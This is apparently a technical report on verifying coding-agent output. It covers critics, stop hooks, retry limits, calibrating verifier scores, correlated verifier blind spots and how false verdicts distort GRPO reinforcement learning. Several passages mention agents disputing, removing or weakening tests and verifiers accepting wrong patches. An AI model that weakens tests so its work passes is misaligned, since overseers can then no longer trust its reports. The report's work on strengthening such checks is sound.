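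| Feedback | Medium problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the previous code | 81.6 | 28.5 |
| The contest judge's verdict and score | 86.0 | 35.5 |
| Arbiter's verdict and failing-input program | 84.1 | 35.8 |
| Arbiter's verdict and diagnosis | 89.2 | 39.1 |

The contest judge runs the official tests, so its verdict is more reliable than Arbiter's. Arbiter's diagnosis still led to better repairs than the judge's verdict did, for both models and at every level of difficulty. Adding the failing-input program to the diagnosis brought no consistent improvement. The result supports using critics that explain what is wrong, although the comparison did not equalise compute and contest problems are much smaller than repositories.

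Pan and colleagues' verifier also wrote a report with its verdict, but the published summary of that component describes no revision after a rejection. In another component of the same study, the agent judged each attempt and tried again up to five times. This raised the score on the same 125 tasks from 75.2% to 80.0%, a gain of six tasks.

Zhang and colleagues' evidence is stronger overall because it covers seven models and repeated runs of every task. It supports trying a separate critic whose findings go back to the agent. Pan and colleagues' result is a good reason to measure the critic's effect before relying on it.

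### Testing a change to the harness

Like any software change, adding a critic or a gate can make an agent fail tasks it used to solve. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a language model that repeatedly edits another agent's harness. The editing model can try a draft on up to three tasks before submitting it, and the system counts a task as fixed only if the agent passes it twice.

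Most drafts failed this test. The edit fixed a failing task it was meant to fix in only 17 of 170 draft evaluations. Across all runs in the study, the edits that models submitted fixed 148 validation tasks and broke 134, counting only changes that reappeared on a rerun. Half of all changes in outcome did not reappear. A team that tries a new critic once on a few failing tasks could easily mistake luck for an improvement, and would not see which passing tasks the critic had broken.

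Adding the full system to four published methods improved all of them, by 0.6 to 10.3 points. The researchers ran each configuration only once, and it is unclear how much the tests themselves contributed. In one comparison, removing the tests lowered the score by 0.3 points, partly because the editing model had stopped using them after nine discouraging results. A trial of a new check should include tasks that the agent already solves and run each task more than once.

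### Stop hooks and retry limits

Current products let a team attach its own checks to events in the agent's run. Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, includes a script that lints files after each edit and another that runs the tests when the agent marks a task complete. If the tests fail, the task stays open and the agent receives an error message. A stop hook runs when the agent finishes responding and can make it continue by giving a reason.

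Claude Code overrides a stop hook that has made the agent continue eight times in a row. But the count resets whenever the agent uses a tool, which it must do to repair a patch. An agent that edits a file after every rejection could continue indefinitely, so a team that wants a firm limit has to keep its own count. When an agent stops at a limit, the harness should also record that the last check failed, so that the stop isn't mistaken for a pass.

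Other systems set tighter limits. Stripe's *Minions* describes coding agents that produce over 1,300 merged pull requests a week, all reviewed by people. The harness runs linters in a loop before it uploads a change to the continuous integration (CI) server, which runs the relevant tests from more than three million. If tests fail and no automatic fix exists, the agent gets one chance to repair the change. After a second CI run, the change goes back to the person who requested it. Stripe cites cost, time and diminishing returns as reasons for this limit.

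There is also a statistical reason to limit retries. Suppose that every version the agent submits is wrong and that the gate accepts each with probability *f*, independently of the others. With *R* repairs allowed, the chance that some wrong version gets through is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^(*R* + 1)

If a check has a false positive rate of 20%, an agent whose every attempt is wrong has a 36% chance of passing at least once when allowed one repair, 49% with two and 74% with five. These figures assume that errors are independent and that every repair fails. Real errors are not independent, and many repairs succeed, but each retry still gives a persistently wrong agent another chance to pass.

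What the harness does when the agent reaches its revision limit matters as much as the limit itself. *ExecCritic* allows five revisions and then submits the latest patch even if it still fails. That makes sense on a benchmark, where a missing patch scores nothing, but in a working repository the harness should hand the patch to a person. *ExecCritic* also lets the agent submit a failing patch when it judges the test to be wrong. A production harness could ask a person to decide in that case.

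*SemaPLC* (2026), a harness for programming industrial controllers, allows two repairs per check and cancels all earlier passes whenever the agent edits the code. Otherwise, the agent could edit a patch in response to a reviewer after it had passed the tests, and the patch could be released without being tested again. *Bounded Loops* (2026) proves that if all the checks share one repair budget, a run must end within a limit that an operator can calculate beforehand. It also distinguishes a faulty patch from an inconclusive check, for instance when a test server is down. Asking the agent to repair its code after an inconclusive check could lead it to change correct code.

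### A layout for one repository

Suppose an online shop keeps its website in a Python repository. The full test suite takes 20 minutes on the CI server, and the tests related to a typical change take one minute. The layout below runs the fast checks before the slow ones. The numbers of repairs are starting points that the shop should adjust after measuring its own results.

| When | What runs | What the agent receives on failure | Repairs allowed |
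|---|---|---|---|
| After each edit | The parser, and the linter's rules for definite errors, on the changed file | The error lines | No separate limit |
| At completion | In a clean copy: rules about the change, the type checker, the reproduction test with and without the patch, and the related tests | The names of the failing tests and the relevant output | Two |
| After those checks pass | A critic with the issue, the patch and a working copy of the site | Each finding, with the command that demonstrates it | One |
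| Before merging | The full test suite and security tools on the CI server | The new failures | One |

The system prompt also contains a short instruction to write a reproduction test and to run changed code as a customer would. The harness keeps each message brief. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) describes checks that extract only the relevant errors from build and test output, which leaves more of the agent's context for the task.

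After every repair, the harness repeats the completion checks. The counts never reset, so the agent can make at most four repairs before a person takes over. The harness also calls a person in these cases:

- A check cannot give an answer after a second try.
- The agent disputes a test, or the patch removes or weakens one.
- The critic still has an unanswered finding when its one repair is used up.
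- The change touches payments, logins or stored customer data.

At first, a person approves every merge. Later, the shop might merge low-risk changes automatically. Wang and Smith describe this approach for OpenHands, where an automated reviewer rates each pull request's risk and sends high-risk ones to a human.

The page-count bug would go through this layout as follows. A customer reports that a category with 20 products ends with an empty page. The agent replaces the faulty formula with `math.ceil(items / per_page)` but forgets to import `math`. The linter reports the undefined name right after the edit, and the agent adds the import. When the agent finishes, the reproduction test fails on the old code and passes on the new code, and the related tests pass.

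The critic then opens a category with no products. The old formula gave one page for an empty list, but the new one gives zero, so the site now returns "page not found". No existing test covers this case. The critic reports the address it opened and the error it received. The agent changes the page handler so that the first page always exists, and adds a test for an empty category.

The harness repeats the completion checks, which pass, and sends the change to the CI server. One currency conversion test fails there, but it also fails without the patch, so the harness does not count it against the agent. The agent has used one of its four repairs. The person reviewing the merge sees the patch, both new tests and the critic's finding, and can decide what customers should see in an empty category, which the original report did not cover.

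## Measuring and calibrating a verifier

The online shop's layout allows two repairs after the completion checks and one after the critic's review, and a person approves every merge. These settings are guesses. Before the shop changes them, or lets any patch merge without a person's approval, it needs to know how often its checks accept wrong patches and reject correct ones. It can find out by running the checks on patches that somebody has already judged and counting the mistakes.

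### Collecting and labelling patches

The patches used to measure a verifier should come from the agent the team will use, working in the same harness on the same kinds of task. The test writer that Mohsin and colleagues trained caught fewer wrong patches the less they resembled its training data. Its false positive rate was 9% on familiar faults, 16% on faults made by unfamiliar rules, 21% on variants written by an unfamiliar model, and 26% on real mistakes by independent systems. A team that measured it only on familiar faults would therefore underestimate its false positive rate on real mistakes.

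Somebody then labels each patch as correct or wrong, using a stronger standard than the verifier. If the verifier is the project's test suite, it can't also supply the labels, because every patch it accepted would count as correct. The shop could use a larger set of tests, plus a developer who compares each patch with the issue and tries unusual inputs. The developer should not see the verifier's result, which might influence the label. A second developer should label some of the same patches, because people are inconsistent, as METR found with its maintainers.

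The sample must include patches that the verifier rejected, because labelling only accepted patches gives the verifier's precision but neither of its error rates. If a team samples the two groups at different rates, such as by labelling 100 of 500 accepted patches and 50 of 500 rejected ones, it also has to correct for the difference.

| | Labelled correct | Labelled wrong | Each label stands for | Estimated correct | Estimated wrong |
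|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 76 | 24 | 5 patches | 380 | 120 |
| Rejected | 2 | 48 | 10 patches | 20 | 480 |

The estimated false positive rate is 120/600, or 20%. Dividing the raw counts would give 24/72, or 33%, because the sample contains too few rejected patches. The estimated true positive rate is 380/400, or 95%, but it depends heavily on the two correct patches found among the rejected ones, so the shop should label more rejected patches before relying on this estimate.

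### How many patches are enough

A verifier that accepts no wrong patches in a small trial may still have a substantial false positive rate. The limit given earlier for planted faults applies here too. A verifier with a false positive rate of *f* has a chance of (1 − *f*)^*n* of rejecting all *n* wrong patches in an independent sample, and setting this to 5% gives the upper limit:

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

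The right-hand column below shows the uncertainty for a verifier that accepts a fifth of the wrong patches, calculated with the Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a proportion.

| Wrong patches in the sample | Upper limit if the verifier accepts none | 95% interval if it accepts 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10–37% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 12–32% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 16–25% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 18–23% |

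Only wrong patches count towards this sample size. If the agent is right four times in five, the shop has to label about 1,500 patches to find 300 wrong ones.

Several attempts at the same task also carry less information than the same number of attempts at different tasks. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of rule-based answer checkers in which errors on eight attempts at one problem had a correlation of 0.53. With *m* attempts per task and a correlation of ρ, the attempts are worth about this many independent ones:

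*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Eight attempts at the same task count as only 1.7 independent attempts, so 300 wrong patches collected eight to a task would count as about 64 independent ones. If the shop can label only a fixed number of patches, it should spread the labels over as many tasks as possible.

### Measuring scores

A verifier that gives scores needs two further measurements. One is AUC, which measures how well the scores rank correct patches above wrong ones. Suppose three correct patches score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The correct patch scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong patch, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie counts as half. Random scores give an AUC of about 0.5.

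AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged, even though a score of 0.9 would become 0.45. To test whether the scores match observed frequencies, the shop sorts its labelled patches into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share of patches in that bin that are correct. The table shows an invented example with 200 patches.

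| Average score | Patches | Correct | Share correct | Gap | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 4 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 40 | 22 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

A reliability diagram plots the fourth column against the first. The points of a calibrated verifier lie on the diagonal. Here they fall well below it at the high end, where the verifier is overconfident. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of patches in each bin:

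ECE = (30 × 0.10 + 40 × 0.15 + 60 × 0.30) / 200 = 0.135

A verifier can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still be useless. If 40% of an agent's patches are correct, a program that scores every patch 0.4 has an ECE of zero, but its scores don't separate correct patches from incorrect ones. Small bins also inflate ECE. In a bin of ten patches that each have an even chance of being correct, the average gap between the mean score and the fraction of correct patches is 0.12, even when the verifier scores every patch 0.5.

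### Rescaling scores

If the scores rank patches well but don't match the observed frequencies, the shop can convert them using labelled patches. Platt scaling, named after John Platt, fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*. In a common version, it first turns a raw score *s* into log-odds, *x* = ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)), and then computes:

rescaled score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*ax* + *b*)))

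The best fit to the table has *a* = 0.47 and *b* = −0.38. It lowers a score of 0.9 to 0.66, which is much closer to the true 0.60. It also raises a score of 0.1, which was already accurate, to 0.19, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can't match all five bins.

Isotonic regression assumes nothing about the shape of the curve except that a higher raw score never gets a lower rescaled one. It replaces each score with the share of patches that were correct at that score. Where a higher score has a lower share, it merges the neighbouring groups. For example, if 26 of the 40 patches at 0.7 had been correct, that share would be higher than the share at 0.9, so both groups would get their combined share of 62%.

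In this example isotonic regression lowers the ECE to zero, compared with 0.07 for Platt scaling, but only because the ECE is measured on the same patches used for fitting. Isotonic regression can overfit a small sample, so Platt scaling is often safer with a few hundred labels or fewer. The shop should fit either curve on one set of patches and measure the ECE on another. Neither method helps much if the ranking is poor, because Platt scaling keeps the order of the scores as long as *a* is positive, and isotonic regression only adds ties.

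### Setting the threshold from costs

Once the scores are calibrated, the shop can work out which patches to accept from the costs of the two errors. Suppose a patch is correct with probability *q*. Accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × *C*wrong, where *C*wrong is the cost of accepting a wrong patch. Rejecting it has an expected cost of *q* × *C*correct, where *C*correct is the cost of rejecting a correct one. Accepting is cheaper when:

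*q* > *C*wrong / (*C*wrong + *C*correct)

If accepting a wrong patch is four times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the threshold is 4/5, or 80%. A pass/fail verifier has no score, so the number to compare with the threshold is its precision. The shop's verifier has a precision of 76%, which is below this threshold, so a pass is not enough to justify a merge.

A score of 0.9 is well above the threshold. If the score is accurate, accepting the patch has an expected loss of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 units. But if only 60% of patches with that score are correct, the expected loss is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 units for accepting and 0.6 units for rejecting, so each acceptance loses one unit more on average than a rejection would.

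In the table's example, a gate that accepts only the top bin lets through 24 wrong patches, for a loss of 96 units, and rejects 53 correct ones, for a loss of 53. The total loss is 149 units, compared with 89 for rejecting all 200 patches. After rescaling, no bin reaches 0.8, so the shop would know that this verifier isn't good enough to accept any patch by itself.

A person can review the uncertain patches. If a reliable review costs half a unit, the harness would accept patches that score above 0.875, reject those below 0.5 and send the rest to a person, because reviewing those costs less on average than either accepting or rejecting them. The shop should measure the error rates of its chosen thresholds on new patches, because a threshold tends to perform better on the sample used to choose it than it will in use.

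### SWE-RM: two verifiers that seemed equally good

The clearest evidence that these measurements matter for coding agents comes from SWE-RM, a verifier that Shum and colleagues presented in December 2025. It reads the patch and the full record of the agent's run and computes its score from the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no". The two scoring models compared in the first section were early versions of SWE-RM, which the researchers call A and B.

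| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from choosing the best attempt | 4.7 points | 4.5 points |
| AUC | 0.764 | 0.669 |
| ECE | 0.077 | 0.210 |
| Training examples | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Correct to wrong examples | 2 to 1 | 1 to 4 |
| Where the examples came from | Several agents and task collections | One agent and one task collection |
| Result when used as a reward | Steady improvement | Unstable training, then collapse |

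Only the top score matters when a harness picks one attempt, but in reinforcement learning every attempt's score affects how the model changes. An AUC of 0.669 means verifier B would score a wrong attempt above a correct one in about a third of pairs, compared with a quarter for verifier A. B also gave some correct attempts very low scores and some wrong ones very high scores.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of calibration, because B was also worse at ranking. Shum and colleagues argue that the two faults cause separate problems, with bad ranking rewarding the wrong attempts and bad calibration making rewards too large or too small. That is plausible, but testing it would require two verifiers with the same AUC and different ECEs.

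The ratio of correct to wrong training examples affected calibration far more than ranking. On attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, a verifier trained with two correct examples for every wrong one had an AUC of 0.805 and an ECE of 0.080. With eight wrong examples for every correct one, the AUC fell only to 0.778, but the ECE rose to 0.349. Rescaling might have corrected much of the calibration error, since the ranking was nearly as good. More training data also improved calibration, with an ECE of 0.481 at 500 examples and 0.067 at 100,000.

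Long runs were another source of error. With a limit of 32,000 tokens (pieces of text), the verifier could score only 12.5% of attempts, and the attempts it chose solved 67.4% of tasks. Raising the limit to 256,000 tokens let it score every attempt and increased the share of tasks solved to 74.4%.

The final SWE-RM had an ECE of 0.051 on Qwen3-Coder-Flash's attempts and 0.047 on those of the larger Qwen3-Coder-Max. Choosing among 32 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task, it raised the share solved from 51.6% to 62.0% for Flash and from 67.0% to 74.6% for Max. An older verifier, from SWE-Gym, had almost the same AUC on Flash's attempts (0.776, against 0.783 for SWE-RM), but the attempts it chose solved only 51.2% of tasks, no better than a single attempt. One likely reason is that Shum and colleagues calculated AUC over attempts at all tasks together. A verifier can score well on that measure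 by recognising easy tasks, which doesn't help it choose between two attempts at the same task. A team that plans to choose among attempts should also calculate AUC within each task.

Shum and colleagues then trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with four kinds of reward. Rewards that combined the hidden tests with SWE-RM's score brought it to 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. The same models also attempted four other benchmarks, with these scores:

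| Reward used in training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated verifier | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The model trained with the poorly calibrated verifier scored 15.0 on Terminal-Bench, half the score of the model trained with tests alone. That verifier was a third early version, trained on only 5,000 examples, and it also ranked attempts less well. The comparison doesn't include the model's score before this training, so it is unclear whether the bad reward made the model worse or just failed to improve it.

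SWE-RM's labels come from fail-to-pass tests, so its scores estimate the chance that a patch passes those tests. Under these labels, CodeStory's SymPy patch would count as correct. Yu and colleagues found that about one in five patches accepted by SWE-bench's tests failed stronger ones. If the same share of passing patches were wrong among those SWE-RM scores at 0.9, about 72% of the patches with that score would be correct, which is below the 0.8 threshold. Shum and colleagues removed tasks that no attempt had solved, which removes some overly strict tests but not weak ones. A team that uses such a verifier as a gate should recalibrate it with labels from a stronger standard than fail-to-pass tests.

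### Why calibration decays

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The false positive rates cited in the first section are for Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the verifiers had higher false positive rates when they checked stronger models.

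Weaker models often contradict themselves or make other surface errors. When a stronger model makes a mistake, such as overlooking a case early on, the rest of its reasoning tends to follow consistently from it. Zhou and colleagues had a separate model look for surface errors, which found fewer in answers from stronger models. None of the tasks involved code, so the size of the effect may differ for patches.

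A verifier can appear to improve while its false positive rate rises. Suppose it accepts 95% of correct patches and 32% of wrong ones, and the agent is right 40% of the time. The verifier's precision is then 66%, compared with 40% for accepting every patch. If a new agent is right 80% of the time and the false positive rate rises to 83%, precision rises to 82%, but that is only two points better than accepting every patch.

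A verifier's scores can lose their calibration even if it separates correct patches from wrong ones as well as before. Suppose a score of 0.9 is accurate when 40% of patches are correct. If that share falls to 10%, for example because the team starts giving the agent harder tasks, a patch that scores 0.9 has only a 60% chance of being correct.

Evidence on drift during training is mixed. *Checking the Checkers* treats drift as a hypothesis for verifiers that have a reference answer, since the main evidence comes from a verifier without one. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a judge that stayed calibrated while being used to train Qwen3-1.7B. Over 100 training steps and 25,600 answers, the judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy, and its AUC was 0.956. Drift is therefore avoidable in at least some cases, though this run was short and the model was small.

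*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) found that a fixed verifier agreed less and less with an outside panel of judges as the image generator changed. The researchers then updated the verifier between five rounds of training, using labels it had produced itself. Each update helped briefly, but the best correlation with the panel still fell from 0.50 in the first round to 0.19 in the last. Recalibration therefore needs labels from an independent source. For coding agents, *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen team, argues that developers have to keep improving the verifier as the agent improves.

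The shop should repeat its measurement whenever it changes the model, the harness or the kind of work it assigns. A small sample will reveal only large changes. With 60 wrong patches from before the change and 60 from after, a standard significance test would detect a rise in the false positive rate from 20% to 40% about two times in three, but a rise to 25% only about one time in ten.

### Verifiers that share blind spots

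Verifiers often fail on the same patches, especially when they use similar models. When they do, adding a second verifier catches fewer of the first one's misses than it would if their errors were independent. For example, two verifiers that each accept 30% of wrong patches would both accept only 9% of them if their errors were independent, but more if their errors overlap.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven developers. The judges decided how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people on each of 1,000 pairs. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The formula for repeated attempts at one task applies here too, and gives:

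9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes

With this correlation between judges, a panel of any size is worth at most about 2.6 independent votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than its best member at 71.8%. A majority of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, and on 51 pairs all nine were wrong.

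Some of these pairs are ambiguous, so a judge that disagrees with most people isn't always wrong. But a different task, choosing the better of two responses, gave a similar figure of 2.0 votes.

The same problem affects checks that run one after another. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculates how much reliability each extra check adds. In the paper's example, half of the incoming answers are correct. Each check accepts every correct answer and, on average, 30% of wrong ones, and the verdicts of any two checks on a wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3.

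| Checks that an answer must pass | Share correct if errors are independent | Share correct with correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

Later checks add less because the wrong answers that reach them have already fooled the earlier ones. If some wrong answers fool every check, there is a limit that no number of checks can exceed. With *p* for the share of incoming answers that are correct and *b* for the share of wrong ones that no check ever catches, the limit is:

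*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

If half the answers are correct and the checks share a blind spot covering 10% of the wrong ones, at most 91% of accepted answers will be correct. Real checks also reject some correct answers, and Han shows that a long enough series of checks can then make the result worse. He tested the theory only on simulated data, but the arithmetic holds wherever errors are correlated in this way.

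The shop can measure the correlation by running both verifiers on the same labelled patches. Suppose each accepts 30 of 100 wrong patches, and 15 of those are accepted by both. The correlation is then (0.15 − 0.30²) / (0.30 × 0.70), or about 0.29. Multiplying the two false positive rates, which assumes the verifiers are independent, would give 9% for the pair instead of the true 15%.

There is some evidence of shared blind spots in code as well. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that tests written by language models missed human mistakes much more often than models' mistakes. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a study of hardware code in which one agent accepted another's faulty output, and attributes this to their similar training. Verifiers that use different kinds of evidence are more likely to fail on different patches. That may be why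 combining tests with a model judge worked so much better in R2E-Gym than using either alone.

### Checking a verifier written for one task

When a model writes tests for a new bug, those tests may check only a handful of patches, so there is no large sample for calibrating them as a verifier. The alternative is to run them on a few solutions already known to be correct or incorrect.

In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a harness that does part of this automatically. A coding agent writes a verifier without seeing a reference solution or any attempt at the task. Where the task allows, the harness then runs the verifier on something known to be wrong, such as the project before any work has been done. If the verifier crashes or accepts the wrong input, the agent gets one chance to rewrite it. The new version replaces the old one only if it passes the same test.

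To score these verifiers, the researchers compared them with each benchmark's official one, after checking that the official one was itself reliable. They used five tests:

- It accepts the reference solution.
- It accepts some candidate solutions and rejects others.
- If someone deletes one of its checks, at least one candidate gets a different verdict.
- A person has examined every verdict that contradicts the intended label.
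- Three runs give the same verdicts.

For SWE-bench Verified, the candidates were the developers' fix, an empty patch and the developers' fix with one added line removed. Of 140 tasks, 138 passed all five tests. The other two, both from SymPy, failed because their verdicts changed between runs. The researchers applied only some of the tests to Terminal-Bench. They also used the method to find weak official verifiers. In DeepSWE, which has handwritten checks, the verifiers for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to a reference solution with one block of changes missing.

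The generated verifiers mostly had the opposite fault of rejecting correct solutions. On 33 Terminal-Bench tasks, verifiers from Veritas rejected 97% of attempts that did nothing and 89% of solutions that the researchers had cut short or corrupted, but they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions (95% interval roughly 30% to 62%).

Several of the faulty verifiers in the paper's case studies required details that the task left open. In one Terminal-Bench task, verifiers from two other harnesses relied on a wrong guess at the exact answer and rejected the reference solution. Veritas instructs its agent to make each check as loose as it can be while still separating correct solutions from wrong ones, for example by checking the type of an error instead of its exact message. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, removing this rule and the other rules for writing checks lowered agreement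 with the official verdicts from 0.79 to 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Veritas agreed with the official verdicts more closely than seven other harnesses using the same model, scoring 0.72 on SWE-bench Verified against 0.69 for the next best. Repeated runs of one harness on another benchmark differed by 0.04 to 0.08, so this 0.03 lead could be chance. With GPT-5.6-sol as the model, OpenAI's own harness did better than Veritas. Zhang, Bai and colleagues note that they constructed most of the candidates, and that real agents' mistakes may be harder to catch.

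Running a generated verifier on the unrepaired code, as Veritas does, can show that the verifier is too lenient but not that it is too strict. To test for strictness, the shop needs a correct solution, which a new bug doesn't have. It can instead have its agent write verifiers for 60 past bugs without seeing the fixes, then run each verifier on the old code and on the merged fix. If the verifiers reject 20 of the 60 fixes, the shop can expect the agent's verifiers for similar new bugs to reject about a third of correct patches, or more if those patches differ from what a developer would write.

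## What wrong verdicts do to training

When a verifier's verdicts serve as rewards in training, its errors change the model itself. Studies seem to disagree about how much harm this does. Some models have learned almost as well from a verifier that was often wrong as from a perfect one, while others lost nearly all their skill because of one kind of verifier error. The way training turns verdicts into changes to the model helps explain the difference.

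### From verdicts to updates

Much reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. One training step works as follows:

1. The model makes several separate attempts, or rollouts, at the same task, often eight.
2. The verifier gives each rollout a reward of 1 if it accepts the program and 0 if it rejects it.
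3. The algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group and computes the rollout's advantage.
4. It adjusts the model so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A larger advantage gives a stronger push.

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of eight programs are correct, and the verifier accepts both and one wrong program. The average reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each accepted program gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about +1.3, and each rejected one gets about −0.8. Training therefore reinforces the wrong program as much as the correct ones. With accurate verdicts, the wrong program would have had an advantage of −0.6 and the correct ones +1.7, so the mistake also makes training reinforce the correct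 programs less.

If the wrong program is the only one the verifier accepts, the average falls to 0.125 and the standard deviation to 0.331. The program's advantage is then about +2.6, twice as large as before, because GRPO gives more weight to an accepted program when few others in its group pass.

False positives therefore distort training most on hard tasks. Suppose the model writes programs in groups of eight, and a verifier accepts every correct program and 10% of wrong ones, with independent errors. On a task the model solves 5% of the time, 53% of the groups with an accepted program would contain no correct one, so they would reinforce only wrong code. On a task the model solves half the time, the share would be about one in 450.

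When the verifier accepts all eight programs or none of them, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing.

### Random errors and Youden's index

The simplest errors to analyse are random ones, where the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the program is correct. A correct program then earns an average reward equal to the true positive rate (TPR), and a wrong one earns an average equal to the false positive rate (FPR). Subtracting the group's average takes the same amount from both, so the difference between them stays at TPR − FPR. Statisticians call this difference Youden's index, or *J*. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the average gap in advantage between a correct program and a wrong one:

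gap = *J* / √(*s*(1 − *s*))

Here *s* is the share of all programs that the verifier accepts. The formula is exact only for very large groups. The table applies it to a hard task, where one program in ten is correct.

| Verifier | TPR | FPR | *J* | Gap in advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 1 | 3.33 |
| Only false negatives | 75% | 0% | 0.75 | 2.85 |
| Only false positives | 100% | 25% | 0.75 | 1.60 |
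| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The second and third verifiers have the same *J*, but the one with false positives gives a weaker signal because it accepts so many wrong programs that acceptance is no longer unusual. In groups of eight, the two gaps are closer, at about 1.8 and 1.45. On an easy task, where nine programs in ten are correct, the verifier with false positives gives the stronger signal.

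*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out what this does over a whole training run. If *J* is positive, the share of wrong programs shrinks towards zero, and a lower *J* only slows this. If *J* is zero, there is no consistent change. If *J* is negative, the model gets steadily worse until almost everything it writes is wrong. In this theory, no verifier can help with a task for which the model never produces a correct program, because training has nothing to encourage.

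They tested this on Python problems with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. They created verifiers with known error rates by randomly flipping verdicts from accurate test results. They trained the model on 10,239 problems for 1,410 steps, in groups of eight, and repeated each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 validation problems on the first try.

| *J* | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training | Change in points |
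|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

Every change was in the direction the theory predicts. Training with a verifier only slightly worse than a coin toss destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. The length limit may explain part of that fall, because a failing model can start writing answers that exceed it, and those earned no reward even if they were making progress.

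At *J* = 0.3, false positives harmed training more than false negatives did. The formula for the gap may explain this, because most of these problems were hard for the model. In the theory of Rad and colleagues, the verifier with only false positives is better late in training, when nearly every program is correct, but these runs never got near that point.

Noise may affect more than the speed of learning. The noisy runs were still behind when they ended, and nobody knows whether they would have caught up. Many developers also add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati et al., 2025) proves that with such a penalty, random errors lower the level of performance at which the model settles, however long training lasts. This is because noise weakens the reward signal but leaves the penalty just as strong.

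*J* is also a quick way to judge a possible reward. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, *J* is only about 0.02 for the agents' own tests, so an agent rewarded for passing them would learn almost nothing, even if the errors were random.

### How much random error a model can tolerate

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (April 2026), whose experiments Gupta and Joshi summarise, trained models on short Python problems while reversing some of the test verdicts. In one version, they reversed every verdict in a group, so accepted programs became rejected and rejected ones accepted. With up to 15% of groups reversed, the best validation reward stayed within 2 points of the run without noise. Reversing 10% of individual verdicts did more harm, lowering the reward by 3.0 to 4.7 points. The validation set had only 90 problems, so that drop is about three or four problems.

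*J* alone would predict the opposite order, since it is 0.7 when whole groups are reversed and 0.8 when individual verdicts are reversed. Groups with no correct program may explain the difference. If the noise reverses all the verdicts in such a group, all eight programs pass and every advantage is still zero. If each verdict instead has a 10% chance of being reversed, at least one wrong program passes in 57% of these groups, and a program that is the only one to pass gets an advantage of +2.6. The resulting updates favour no particular kind of program, so they tend to cancel out over time, but they make every training step less reliable.

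Tolerance for noise also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Lv and colleagues, who reversed the rewards for a share of the training questions. With 40% reversed, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when trained without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, although *J* was still 0.4.

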